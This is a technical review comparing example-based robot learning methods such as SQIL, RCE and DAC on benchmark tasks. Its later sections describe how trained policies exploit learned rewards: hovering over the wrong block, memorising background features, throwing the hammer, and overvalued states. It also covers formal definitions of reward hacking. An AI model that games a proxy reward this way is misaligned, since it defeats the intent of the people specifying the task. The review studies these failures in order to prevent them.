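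Eysenbach and colleagues included versions of PURL and ORIL in their comparison on success examples, both with η = 0.5. Neither made any progress on the hammering and bin-picking tasks that RCE solved. These failures are weak evidence about how well the two methods handle hidden successes, because an agent that never succeeds has no successes in its buffer. Those versions also lacked the gradient penalty that DAC had in the same comparison.

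### What the buffer has to cover

At the start of training, the buffer may contain no open drawers, which makes ρ infinite for the examples. SQIL's average label is then 1. The formulas for DAC's reward and RCE's odds have no upper limit, so the network and any regularisation determine how large these values become.

The methods also differ in where this high value first appears. Kostrikov and colleagues train DAC's critic only on transitions from the buffer, so the agent has to reach a state that the discriminator scores highly before the critic is trained on a high reward. SQIL and RCE train their value estimates directly on the examples, so the estimates are high there before the agent has ever succeeded. Ablett and colleagues suspect that methods with a discriminator usually don't train the critic on the examples because targets of very different sizes could make training unstable.

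All three methods need data that connects earlier states to success. If the buffer has no transition that moves the drawer, bootstrapping can't carry value from the open drawer back to the closed one, and any value the network assigns to approaching the drawer is extrapolated from similar-looking states.

The table lists the assumptions each method makes when it learns from success examples.

| | DAC | SQIL | RCE |
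|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the examples | The original uses them, but states alone are enough | The original needs them; the adapted version takes them from the current policy | Not needed; the current policy supplies them |
| What follows success | No assumption unless success ends the episode, in which case the examples need an absorbing state | The adapted version assumes that a success state leads to itself | No assumption |
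| Coverage | The agent must reach rewarded states before the critic can learn from them | The examples train the Q-values, but the buffer must connect them to the start | The examples train the classifier, but the buffer must connect them to the start |
| Several kinds of success | The most-used kind loses reward, and log ρ turns negative below ρ = 1 | The most-used kind loses some reward | The most-used kind loses reward in proportion to ρ |
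| The person's habits | Must match the buffer if ρ is to reflect success | Must match the buffer if ρ is to reflect success | Must match the buffer; the worst-case version drops this condition |

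## Which method needs the fewest examples and the least interaction?

Learning from success examples requires a person to prepare the examples and a robot to take steps in its environment. For the real arm that opened the drawer, preparing the examples took less than a minute, while the training steps took about 100 minutes.

On present evidence, SQIL needs the fewest interaction steps of the three methods, as long as it uses a squared loss and, on some tasks, training targets that span several steps. Two large benchmarks give conflicting results, mostly because of how SQIL was set up in the earlier one. Neither benchmark tested how few examples each of the three methods needs.

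### RCE wins in 2021

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven tasks in which the agent received measured positions. In five, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, put a lid on a box or move an object from one bin to another. In the other two, a simulated hand had to open a door or hammer in a nail. The agent had 200 success examples for each task, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

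RCE had the highest score on all seven tasks. SQIL was the best of the other methods, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks, where it learned more slowly than RCE and levelled off at a lower score. DAC and the other methods that learn a separate reward made no progress on hammering or bin picking.

Three other tasks used camera images. The agent had to reach for an object whose position changed between episodes, reach for one whose size changed, or clear an object off the table. Every method made some progress on the two reaching tasks, and RCE progressed fastest. Only RCE made progress on clearing the table.

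Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that RCE learns faster because it has no separate reward model to train. SQIL has none either, and it learned the image-based reaching task faster than the methods that train one. That supports their explanation for DAC's slower learning, but the lack of a reward model can't explain why RCE beat SQIL.

### SQIL wins in the later benchmark

Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples for Learning without Rewards or Demonstrations*, another version of the paper with the real drawer. They used 19 simulated tasks and two real ones, again with 200 examples per simulated task and five seeds. The simulated tasks included the arm and hand tasks from the 2021 benchmark, and others in which an arm had to stack blocks or insert one into a slot with less than a millimetre of clearance.

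SQIL outperformed RCE on almost every task. RCE now did worse than all the other methods on the hand tasks, though in 2021 it had been the only method to learn hammering. DAC learned only the simplest block task, reaching for a block. On both benchmarks, therefore, DAC struggles with hard tasks when it has no extra help.

Scores on the original hand tasks should be read with some caution, because Ablett and colleagues found that agents could earn high scores by hitting the door handle without grasping it, or by throwing the hammer. They made new versions of these tasks in which each action is a small change of position rather than an absolute target position. The agents moved much more realistically in these versions.

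The change also made a third hand task learnable, in which the hand had to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. No method had scored anything after 1.5 million steps with the original actions, but many solved the task with the new ones. For this task they also changed which measurements the agent received. On the block tasks, reducing the control rate from 20 actions a second to 5 brought what they call major improvements. How the designer sets up the actions can therefore matter more than the choice between DAC, SQIL and RCE.

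### Why the rankings disagree

The version of SQIL tested in the 2021 benchmark was a copy of RCE with two changes. It used what Eysenbach and colleagues call the "standard Bellman loss", and it left out n-step returns, which are training targets that use information from ten steps ahead.

N-step returns can greatly reduce the amount of training an agent needs. An episode on the simulated arm lasted 151 steps. The value of success at the end has to pass through about 150 training targets to reach the start if each target spans one step, but it can get there through about 15 if each spans ten.

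Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE without n-step returns. It did substantially worse on puck pushing and drawer opening, and slightly worse on a reaching task. So their SQIL lacked a component that RCE needed to do well on at least two of the seven benchmark tasks.

The papers describe SQIL's loss differently. "Standard Bellman loss" normally means the squared error between a Q-value and its target, which the original SQIL uses. According to Ablett and colleagues, the code released with RCE trains its version of SQIL with cross-entropy instead. Both papers report that this version did not use n-step returns.

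Ablett and colleagues then added n-step returns to the SQIL implementation in the released code, and its average result across the tasks was nearly identical to RCE's. This is the strongest evidence about the contradiction, because they changed one thing within the same code. It suggests that most of RCE's lead in 2021 came from n-step returns, and that its special weights and targets contributed little.

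The table sets out the four versions.

| Version | Loss | N-step returns | Result on the 2021 tasks with measured positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCE | Weighted cross-entropy | Yes | Highest score on all seven in 2021 |
| SQIL from 2021 | Squared error or cross-entropy, depending on which paper is right | No | Progress on two tasks |
| SQIL from 2021 with n-step returns | Cross-entropy | Yes | About the same as RCE |
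| SQIL from Ablett and colleagues | Squared error | Yes | Better than RCE on average |

The last row is harder to interpret because the loss was not the only difference. Ablett and colleagues used their own code for this version, and on the arm tasks they also gave the agent the gripper's position and the three most recent observations. The original observations contain positions but not speeds, so an agent can't tell from a single observation whether the puck is moving.

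These richer observations probably don't explain SQIL's lead, since Ablett and colleagues also trained RCE with them and SQIL still did better in almost every case. But their SQIL also differs from RCE in labeling the agent's own data −1 and treating each success example as its own next state, so their tests don't show how much of the gain comes from the squared loss.

They also looked for an explanation in RCE's theory and found a mistake in one of the proofs. Eysenbach and colleagues had claimed that RCE's updates are equivalent to value iteration, which works out the value of the best possible behaviour. The proof describes policy evaluation, which works out the value of the current policy, so it doesn't establish the convergence result.

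Ablett and colleagues prove that, despite the mistake, an exact solution to RCE's objective gives the correct Q-values for the current policy, so one can see RCE as alternating between evaluating its policy and improving it. Many successful methods do this, so the mistake doesn't explain why RCE learned more slowly.

### Two versions of DAC

The two benchmarks also used different versions of DAC. In both, the discriminator saw only states and had a gradient penalty, but much of the rest changed:

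- **Absorbing states:** Eysenbach and colleagues kept them. Ablett and colleagues removed them, because they caused serious errors in bootstrapping when episodes ended only because time ran out.
- **Data for the critic:** The original DAC trains its critic only on the agent's own transitions. Ablett and colleagues trained it on the success examples as well.
- **Policy learner:** Eysenbach and colleagues built on the official DAC code. Ablett and colleagues used soft actor-critic, with n-step returns on the arm and hand tasks.

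The later version of DAC trains its critic on the examples, which gives it an advantage that SQIL and RCE already had. A good result for this version is therefore not evidence that the 2018 method would do as well from success examples.

### Practising parts of the task

An untrained arm that moves at random rarely touches the drawer handle, let alone pulls it, so the buffer lacks the transitions that all three methods need to propagate value from the open-drawer states back to earlier ones.

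Ablett and colleagues deal with this by having the agent practise simpler auxiliary tasks as well. For the drawer these are reaching and grasping, and each has its own set of success examples. They call the approach auxiliary control from examples, or ACE. It works as follows:

1. The agent has a separate policy and a separate set of Q-values for each task, including the main one.
2. A scheduler divides each episode into periods and chooses which policy controls the robot in each period.
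3. All the transitions go into one buffer, and every policy trains on them.

On the simulated arm and hand tasks, each episode has five periods. The scheduler either runs the main policy in all five, or runs the reaching policy in the first, the grasping policy in the second and the main policy in the last three. The reaching policy is easy to learn and soon brings the gripper to the drawer handle. The main policy then starts from there, where even clumsy movements may open the drawer a little.

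The full method, VPACE, adds a penalty on Q-values that rise above those of the success examples. On most tasks, VPACE with SQIL's labels learned faster and more stably than any other method. DAC with the same additions also tended to do well, but needed more steps on average. RCE with auxiliary tasks did consistently worse than both, and its results varied more.

This comparison isn't quite even, because SQIL and DAC had the penalty and RCE did not. Ablett and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that RCE wouldn't benefit from the penalty because its training targets already have such a limit. SQIL needed the penalty on the hardest block tasks, where training with auxiliary tasks but no penalty could make the agent perform worse than practising the main task alone.

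Adding auxiliary tasks and the penalty made a particularly large difference to DAC on the block tasks. DAC alone had learned only to reach, but with these additions it overtook RCE and came close to SQIL. For a hard task, they may therefore save more interaction than switching reward models.

Auxiliary tasks helped less when the main task was easier. Ablett and colleagues think they helped less on the 2021 arm tasks because most of those start from the same position every time and need only short movements. On the original hand tasks, SQIL with the penalty alone did slightly better than the versions with auxiliary tasks.

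The real robot had two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door. SQIL made a little progress but never solved either one. VPACE with SQIL's labels learned to open the drawer consistently in about 100 minutes and the door in about 200, or roughly 25,000 and 50,000 steps at the robot's usual pace. The agents on the simulated block tasks trained for at least 500,000 steps, which would take the real robot over 33 hours.

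The tasks on the real robot needed few steps partly because they were simple. The gripper moved only along a line for the drawer and within a plane for the door, and it started about 20 to 25 centimetres from the handle. The program also made four training updates for every action instead of one, which uses more computing but no more robot time.

Auxiliary tasks take extra work, because somebody has to choose them and prepare examples for each. For the simulated arm and hand, Ablett and colleagues also chose the order in which the agent practised them. "Reach, then grasp, then do the task" roughly describes how to open a drawer, and success examples are supposed to make that kind of information unnecessary.

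### How many examples are enough?

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE with fewer examples on three tasks. It performed about as well as before with 100 examples for reaching, 20 for pushing the puck and 1 for opening the drawer.

These numbers don't follow the difficulty of the movements, since reaching for an object is easier than pulling a drawer open. The drawer may need only one example because the benchmark scores how far it has opened, so an agent that aims for one particular open position will earn a good score on the way there. A person who wanted the drawer open exactly halfway would have to choose that one example carefully.

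More than 200 examples probably wouldn't have helped. In another test, RCE received a fresh set of examples every 100,000 training iterations, and its performance didn't change.

Ablett and colleagues varied the number of examples for VPACE with SQIL's labels, on a task where a robot arm must take one block off another and then stack them. Reducing the number from 200 to 100 made almost no difference. With 10 examples, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy.

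Those figures are for each task the agent practises. Stacking blocks has four auxiliary tasks (release, reach, grasp and lift), so the agent had five sets of examples:

| Examples per task | Total examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | The standard setting |
| 100 | 500 | Almost no change |
| 10 | 50 | Slower learning and a worse final policy |

Even with 50 examples in total, the agent did better than SQIL or RCE with 200 examples of the main task alone, and better than RCE with auxiliary tasks and 200 examples for each. Someone with time to prepare 50 examples may therefore do better to spread them over the stages of a task than to show only the finished result. A person who wants to teach several tasks would also need fewer new examples for the later ones, because most of the auxiliary examples can be reused. For instance, all the reaching examples for stacking also work for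 inserting a block.

About 100 examples per task were enough in both studies. But one study reduced the number only for RCE and the other only for SQIL with additions, on different tasks, so the results don't show which method needs the fewest. Neither study reduced the number for DAC, which may well need more than the others because its discriminator has to learn from the examples what success looks like and can memorise a small set.

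### Learning from recorded data

An agent can avoid new interaction by learning from recorded transitions. Hatch and colleagues tested this with LAEO (learning to achieve examples offline). They left out SQIL and RCE because nobody had yet adapted them to fixed data. Their results therefore don't rank the three methods, but they help explain when a few examples are enough.

LAEO starts by ignoring the success examples. It trains a network f on the recorded trajectories to distinguish states that really followed a given action from states picked at random. With perfect training,

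$$e^{f(s,a,s_f)}=\frac{p(s_f\text{ occurs later}\mid s,a)}{p(s_f)}.$$

If an open drawer is five times as common after a certain pull as it is in the data as a whole, the ratio is 5. The examples come in only afterwards, when LAEO averages this ratio over them to get the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s^*}\big[e^{f(s,a,s^*)}\big].$$

Here $s^*$ is a success example and $c$ is an unknown constant that doesn't affect which action is best. The formula relies on the same assumption as RCE, that the reward for a state is proportional to ρ(s).

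Methods with a learned reward, by contrast, train a classifier on the few success examples and then apply it to the many recorded transitions. Hatch and colleagues expected this to work poorly when examples are scarce, because a network learns more reliably from a large data set than from a small one.

One experiment varied the number of success examples in a task where an arm pushes a block and the agent sees only images. LAEO, which trains no network directly on the success examples, did as well with 1 as with 200. The comparison method, a version of ORIL that trains an ordinary classifier on them, got worse as the number fell.

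LAEO needs a lot of recorded data instead. Hatch and colleagues compared data sets of about 4,000, 31,000 and 300,000 trajectories, each 50 steps long. At the largest size, about 15 million steps, LAEO was still improving, while ORIL had stopped. Using recorded data saves interaction only if someone has already collected it for another purpose.

Across all six tasks, LAEO matched or beat ORIL, PURL and behavioural cloning. On reaching tasks, it did about as well as ORIL and PURL, and all three clearly beat behavioural cloning. Every method was nearly perfect at closing a drawer, but LAEO did much better than the others at pushing a block and opening a window. When the gripper hid the block from the camera, LAEO succeeded in 51.9 percent of attempts, compared with 33.9 percent for ORIL.

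In most of these tests, 45 to 50 percent of the recorded trajectories completed the task. LAEO kept its lead when only 8 to 12 percent did. But its network predicts what happens under the policy that collected the data, so LAEO improves on that policy only once, while SQIL and RCE can keep improving as they train.

### Where the benchmarks have gaps

The largest gap in the evidence is hard tasks with camera images, which matters because many household tasks, such as folding a shirt, are hard to describe without images. RCE and every method compared with it failed on image versions of the harder 2021 tasks. Ablett and colleagues used only measured positions, so SQIL's lead over RCE comes entirely from tasks where the agent knows where everything is. RCE was ahead on the simple image tasks from 2021, but SQIL again lacked n-step returns, and the later tests didn't repeat that comparison.

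The benchmarks also include few tasks that an agent can complete in clearly different ways. Ablett and colleagues say that success looks roughly the same across the examples for each of their tasks, and that their method may not work well when it doesn't. The formulas for ρ(s) predict the largest differences between the methods when success varies, because RCE rewards a neglected kind of success far more strongly than SQIL does. A ranking from tasks with one kind of success may therefore not hold for tidying a room, where an object could go on any of several shelves.

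## How can a policy score well on the learned signal and still fail the task?

A policy can go to the wrong place for two reasons. In reward exploitation, the learned reward is high in states that don't solve the task, and the policy learns to reach them. In overestimation, the reward is correct, but the Q-values learned from it are too high in some states, so the policy goes to those states even though they don't lead to the predicted reward.

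You can tell whether the learned reward or the Q-value is at fault by running the policy and adding up the discounted learned rewards it receives. Suppose a robot arm should stack two blocks but instead stands still gripping both at once, in a state with a Q-value of 11. Under the adapted SQIL's scaled labels of 0.1 and −0.1, a state unlike any example earns −0.1 per step, or −10 in total if the arm stands there forever. No behaviour could earn more than 10, so the Q-value is wrong. If the learned rewards added up to 9 or 10, the Q-value would be roughly accurate and the fault would lie in the reward. A better classifier can help with reward exploitation, but it won't fix Q-values that are wrong despite a correct reward.

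### Freezing the classifier

The most obvious way to use success examples is to train a classifier once, on the examples and on states from a random policy, then freeze it and use its output as the reward. In every success example for the simulated drawer task, the gripper touches the handle. A randomly moving gripper almost never does, so the classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly by the gripper's position alone. An agent trained on this reward soon learns that touching the handle of a closed drawer gives as much reward as opening it and takes less time. Nothing corrects the mistake, because the classifier never trains on the states the new policy reaches.

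VICE, the 2018 forerunner of RCE, keeps training the classifier. In each round, the agent runs its current policy, the classifier trains to separate the success examples from the states the policy just visited, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Once the agent rests its gripper on the handle of the closed drawer, those states become negatives. No success example shows a closed drawer, so the classifier's best output for these states is 0, and it has to use the drawer's position to tell them apart from the successes. DAC corrects this error the same way, but draws its negatives from all past policies.

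Fu and colleagues also build the policy's own action probabilities into the classifier:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Only $p_\theta$, the model of successful states and actions, has to be learned. The reward log D − log(1−D) then simplifies to log $p_\theta$ − log π. The −log π term is the bonus for varied actions that soft methods already add, so log $p_\theta$ is the task reward. It can still vary across states and actions even when the policy matches the examples and D settles at 1/2.

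The experiments compared VICE with a frozen classifier on three simulated tasks. A point had to cross a small maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away, and an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The frozen classifier was trained on equal numbers of success states and states from a random policy. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials. In each pair, the first number is for the objective of succeeding at every step, and the second is for the objective of succeeding at least once.

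| Task | Success states supplied | Frozen classifier | VICE | True reward of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 / 3.93 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 1.61 / 1.01 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

With the frozen classifier, the ant ended up about as far from the goal as it started, or farther. VICE did better than the true reward on two tasks, because a reward of 1 or 0 gives the agent no guidance until it reaches the goal. On the maze, the gap between VICE and the frozen classifier is smaller than the spread between runs. The distances also don't show why the frozen classifier failed. The policies may have exploited it, or it may have given them too little guidance.

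The two objectives matter because a correct classifier can still produce the wrong behaviour if the objective combines its outputs badly. When success at any one moment is enough, the chance of success from a given step is

$$p+(1-p)\,p_{\text{later}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the current state counts as success. With $p$ = 0.2 and a later chance of 0.5, the total is 0.6. This objective suits ringing a bell, since the agent loses nothing when the ringing stops. Fu and colleagues also tried both objectives on an arm that throws a block at a target. The block came within 0.25 of the target under the "at least once" objective and within 0.36 under the "every step" objective, while its average distance was about 0.6 under both. The closest distances varied by about 0.2 across the five trials, so this result is only suggestive.

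### Hovering over the wrong block

Retraining the classifier doesn't prevent every form of reward exploitation. *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2023) describes deceptive rewards, which lead an agent to reproduce only part of what the expert did and avoid the steps that matter.

The paper's smallest example has six states and is modelled on stacking a blue block on a green one. The arm starts at a reset state. The expert reaches the blue block, grasps it, lifts it, moves it over the green block and stays there. A shortcut leads directly from the reset state to hovering over the green block, without the blue one. In the sixth state, the arm has dropped the block. Episodes last five steps, with no discounting. The true reward is 1 for each step the arm stays over the green block and −5 for taking the shortcut. The agent never receives this reward. Instead, a perfect discriminator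 gives the agent 1 for each step that appears in the demonstration and −1 for any other.

| Path | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's path | 1 | 5 |
| Shortcut, then hovering | −1 | 3 |

The learned reward ranks the two paths correctly, but the agent still learns the wrong one. In its first episode it happens to take the shortcut and gets a reward of 1 for each of the four steps it hovers. In each of the next two episodes it sets off towards the blue block, drops it and has to start again, for a learned return of −1. After that, the Q-value at the start is 0.49 for the shortcut and 0.13 for reaching the blue block. The agent therefore takes the shortcut from then on, except when it explores, and gets little more experience of the path that would have earned it 5.

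DAC did much the same on a simulated arm. It had about 6,000 state-action pairs from an expert and at least two million steps of interaction, but it performed very poorly on all four tasks: two kinds of stacking, carrying a block to a zone, and inserting a block into a slot. Behavioural cloning did better with the same amount of data. On a stacking task, DAC's policy learned to reach towards the green block and hover there without touching the blue one.

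Ablett and colleagues fixed this by having the agent practise auxiliary tasks, an approach they later adapted to success examples. In the six-state world, an auxiliary task called "go right" has its own discriminator, trained on the first three steps of the expert's path. Hovering over the green block earns −1 in this task, so the agent has no reason to take the shortcut while practising "go right". The main policy also trains on the resulting transitions, which soon raise the value of the correct path. This works without changing the main reward, which shows that poor exploration is half of the problem.

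A deceptive reward can also arise when nearly all the expert data shows the end of the task. Ablett and colleagues trained DAC's discriminator on expert data that was 95 percent final states, but removing this bias made no difference to DAC's poor results. In later work, they claim that the problem is worse when a discriminator is given only success examples. They did not test this separately, but it is plausible because every stage before the end then looks equally unlike the examples.

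Demonstrations can also mislead an agent. When Ablett and colleagues added 200 steps from expert trajectories to the 200 success examples, using SQIL's labels, the agent's best performance got worse. They suspect the agent exploited the reward, since it now received as much for reaching an intermediate state as for finishing the task.

The choice of examples can also cause this problem. In the obvious expert data for an auxiliary task of opening the gripper, an empty gripper opened near the blocks but never released one. When this task came up while an agent was holding the blue block over the green one, the agent moved the blue block away. Examples of "gripper open" for a stacking robot therefore need to include some where the gripper has just released a block.

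### Background objects and gripper colours

A discriminator can also base its output on features irrelevant to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues tested this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), which introduced TRAIL. They used a simulated arm that had to lift a red cube. The discriminator received camera images and 100 human demonstrations. Each step with the cube lifted added 1 to the score, up to 200. In a second version, the table also held two blocks that were irrelevant to the task and looked the same in the demonstrations as in the agent's episodes.

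The table gives the best score in the first 12 hours of training. Its version of GAIL already used random changes to the images to discourage memorising.

| | Red cube alone | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 30 |
| TRAIL | about 155 | about 180 |

The extra blocks let GAIL's discriminator identify the demonstrations by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each one. On 25 held-out demonstrations, its output fell below 0.5, which means it classified successful human attempts as the agent's. To check this explanation, Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes with the blocks in positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart. GAIL then did much better.

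Limiting the discriminator's overall flexibility can't solve this. To give a useful reward, the discriminator has to detect the red cube's position in the image, and a network that can do that can also detect the other blocks' positions. The discriminator also relies more on those other positions as the agent improves, because lifting the cube no longer distinguishes the expert from the agent.

The agent can't change where the blocks lay at the start, so its reward stays low whatever it does, and it stops learning. But it may pursue a feature that it can change. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that a policy can then converge to states that don't describe any meaningful behaviour. For example, if someone photographed all the open drawers with a lamp on, a robot that could reach the switch might raise its reward by turning on the lamp.

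TRAIL uses two extra sets of images, one from the expert's setting and one from the agent's, which should differ only in irrelevant features. If G is the usual objective for training the discriminator, TRAIL maximises

$$G(\text{expert},\text{agent})-\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{accuracy}\ge\tfrac12\right]G(\text{extra expert},\text{extra agent}).$$

The indicator **1**[...] equals 1 when the discriminator distinguishes the extra sets at least as well as chance, and 0 otherwise. While it is 1, training pushes the discriminator to stop using whatever feature it relies on to separate them. The extra sets normally come from the first frames of each episode, which success examples don't include. But random movement recorded in both settings worked about as well in a test with extra blocks and a gripper of a different colour. Someone providing success examples could therefore use TRAIL by also recording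 some random movement in the place where they made the examples.

The other remedy in the table, early stopping, ends an episode when the discriminator's output stays above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successes rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still use success to tell the two sets apart. Early stopping alone let GAIL reach human performance on lifting, boxing and stacking a cube with another arm, but it did not let GAIL cope with the extra blocks.

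Removing the discriminator doesn't avoid the problem. Żołna and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. SQIL uses the same labels with a different policy learner. These agents eventually scored about half as much as TRAIL with the red cube alone, but made no progress with the extra blocks. The Q-network probably memorised the block positions, as a discriminator would.

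### Throwing the hammer

A policy can also reach the state the person asked for in an unacceptable way, such as by throwing the hammer in the simulated hand tasks. Ablett and colleagues expect such movements would almost certainly damage a real environment.

Unlike hovering over the green block, this behavior does complete the task as the score measures it, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. The objective in example-based control depends only on how soon the agent reaches solved states and how long it stays there, so a gentle pull and a violent one score the same if they open the drawer at the same time. Examples can rule out only damage that remains visible in the final state. If the observation includes a vase beside the drawer and every example shows it intact, states with a broken vase won't match the examples. But an agent that observes only the drawer's position and its own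 can break the vase without lowering its score.

The hammer scores come from the benchmark's reward, so they don't show how such a policy scores on the learned signal. Ablett and colleagues suggest that an agent may not need to match the examples to score well on these tasks. A thrown hammer is no longer in the hand, so a good discriminator might give it a lower reward than the benchmark does.

The designer has to add remedies separately from the examples, and so has to know in advance which kinds of movement to prevent. In the simulator, limiting each action to a small change of position kept the hand from jumping across the workspace. On the real arm, Ablett and colleagues cut the stiffness from 750 to 250 newtons per metre and the force limit from 40 to 20 newtons, and they ended an episode whenever the arm exceeded that limit.

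### Values above the examples

Overestimation can occur even if every reward is right. SQIL's labels make success the best possible outcome, so once training has converged, no state should have a higher value than the success examples. For the training targets, this means that the target for any transition in the buffer must not exceed the target for an example:

$$y(s,s')\le y(s^*,s^*).$$

Before convergence, SQIL's squared loss does not limit the value the network can give an unfamiliar state. Suppose the network gives gripping both blocks a value of 11, while the success examples average 8. With a reward of −0.1, the target one step before the grip is −0.1 + 0.99 × 11, or 10.8. Ten steps before the grip, it is still about 9.0. The whole route to the wrong state therefore gets higher values than the success examples, and the policy follows it because it chooses actions with high Q-values.

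Auxiliary tasks make this more likely. The reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing policies all add transitions to the same buffer, so the main task's Q-function has to estimate values for the situations these policies reach. In many of those situations, the buffer contains no example of the action the main policy would take next, so the training target depends on a guess about that action's value.

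The value penalty in VPACE adds a cost whenever a Q-value leaves its valid range:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}\Big[\max(Q-Q_{\max},0)^2+\max(Q_{\min}-Q,0)^2\Big].$$

The upper limit $Q_{\max}$ is the current average value of the success examples, smoothed over recent batches. The lower limit $Q_{\min}$ is the return from receiving the lowest reward forever, which is −10 with the scaled labels. Unlike the fixed limits in LS-IQ, the upper limit changes with the examples' average value, so it is useful early in training, when that value is still well below 10.

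In the example, the state's value of 11 is 3 above the examples' average of 8, so with λ = 10 its penalty is 10 × 3² = 90. A value of 8 or less would have no penalty. The ordinary loss still pulls the value towards its target, so the penalty doesn't bring it all the way down to 8. If the target stayed at 11, the sum of the two losses would be lowest at a value of (11 + 10 × 8)/11, or about 8.3. With λ = 1 the minimum would be at 9.5, and with λ = 100 at 8.03. The target also falls as the penalty lowers the next state's value, which may be why performance was the same with all three settings.

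An average is a rough limit when the examples vary. If half of them have a value of 9 and half a value of 7, the limit is 8, and a state in the buffer that is as good as the better half incurs a penalty of 10. This could blur real differences between kinds of success, but the effect is hard to judge because the tests used tasks where success always looks much the same.

### Testing the penalty

Ablett and colleagues tested the penalty most closely on two hard tasks: unstacking and restacking two blocks, and inserting a block into the tight slot. They saved agents after 300,000 steps, ran each for one episode and compared its Q-values with the average value of the examples. Without the penalty, the Q-values rose clearly above that average in some states, for instance when the arm had almost inserted the wrong block, and the policies went to those states instead of the goal. With the penalty,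 the Q-values stayed below the average.

On the block tasks, the penalty stopped agents that practised auxiliary tasks from getting worse as training continued, but it made little difference overall on the 2021 arm and hand tasks. On many of the hand tasks, Q-values were far above those of the examples, yet some agents still performed reasonably well. Overestimation does the most harm when it changes which action looks best, and a network can overvalue every action in a state without changing how they rank.

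Two existing ways of restraining Q-values did not work as substitutes. Agents that used them never solved the task, so Ablett and colleagues had to compare them by return instead of success rate.

- **L2 regularisation** adds a cost for the square of every Q-value, which pulls all of them towards 0. A correct value of 8 for a stacked block incurs a larger cost than a wrong value of 5 for a dropped one. Ablett and colleagues suspect it was too harsh on all learning.
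- **Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** lowers the values of actions that don't appear in the data. It has no limit on how large values can become overall, so errors can still build up through bootstrapping.

The value penalty is milder than either, because it has no effect on a Q-value within the valid range.

RCE doesn't need the penalty, because its loss already keeps every transition's target below the examples' target of 1. Yet RCE did worse than SQIL in the same benchmark. One reason is that limiting the targets only helps where overestimation is the main obstacle, which it mostly wasn't on the 2021 tasks. The cross-entropy version of SQIL has the same kind of limit and did no better than RCE.

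RCE can also give a wrong state nearly the same value as success, even though its classifier's output is limited to 1. If the classifier outputs 0.99 for a state where the arm grips both blocks, the odds are 99. Ten steps earlier, discounting has reduced the odds to about 90, but the output is still 0.989. Near the limit, large differences in odds become tiny differences in the output that the policy trains on. This may make the policy slow to learn to choose a slightly better action over a good one, though nobody has tested whether this explains RCE's results.

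The penalty gives only partial protection if the reward is wrong. It can prevent a wrongly rewarded state from having a much higher value than the examples, but the two can still have equal value. If the wrongly rewarded state is also easier to reach, the policy will go there.

### How small does the error in the reward have to be?

A learned reward is never exactly right, so it would help to know how much error is harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. This condition is very demanding because the return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state.

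Suppose the true reward is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, and the learned reward is the same except that it gives 0.1 to a harmless-looking wrong state. One policy has the drawer open 50 percent of the time and never visits the wrong state. Another has it open 49 percent of the time and spends 20 percent in the wrong state. The second policy scores higher on the learned reward, 0.51 to 0.50, although it is worse at the task. If the error were only 0.01, the learned reward would still misrank some pairs of policies whose open-drawer times are closer together.

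The general result covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every small adjustment to it. One example is the set of all policies that choose actions at random with some probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. A learned reward that is informative but slightly wrong is therefore always hackable in principle.

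The result is different for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates both results and corrects the second one. If the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, for any reward function there is another that is informative and unhackable but ranks the policies differently, for example by treating two of them as equal. This is of some use when a person chooses between a few finished policies, but of little use during training, where the policy network can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

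These results show that harmful changes exist, but not that training will find them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition of reward hacking. Given a base policy and a substitute reward that correlates with the true one under that policy, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the substitute does worse on the true reward than the base policy. If a cloned base policy opens the drawer in 60 percent of attempts and further training on a learned reward lowers that to 40 percent, the result counts as reward hacking. If the base policy is untrained and never opens the drawer, no policy can do worse, so even an agent that hovers over the handle forever doesn't count. The choice of base policy therefore matters a great deal in example-based control, which usually starts from an untrained policy.

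Skalse and colleagues also show that a reward usually isn't safe even if its only flaw is that it leaves something out. Success examples of an open drawer leave out everything else the person cares about, such as an undamaged handle. Even a perfect reward for open drawers can therefore be hackable with respect to what the person wants overall, as in the thrown hammer example.

For a particular policy, the harm depends on where the errors are. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the states in the buffer, and let $d_B(s)$ be how common a state is there. The regret of a policy is how much true return it loses compared with the best policy π*. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned reward, and we measure returns as averages per step, a short calculation gives

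$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon\left(\max_s\frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_B(s)}+\max_s\frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_B(s)}\right).$$

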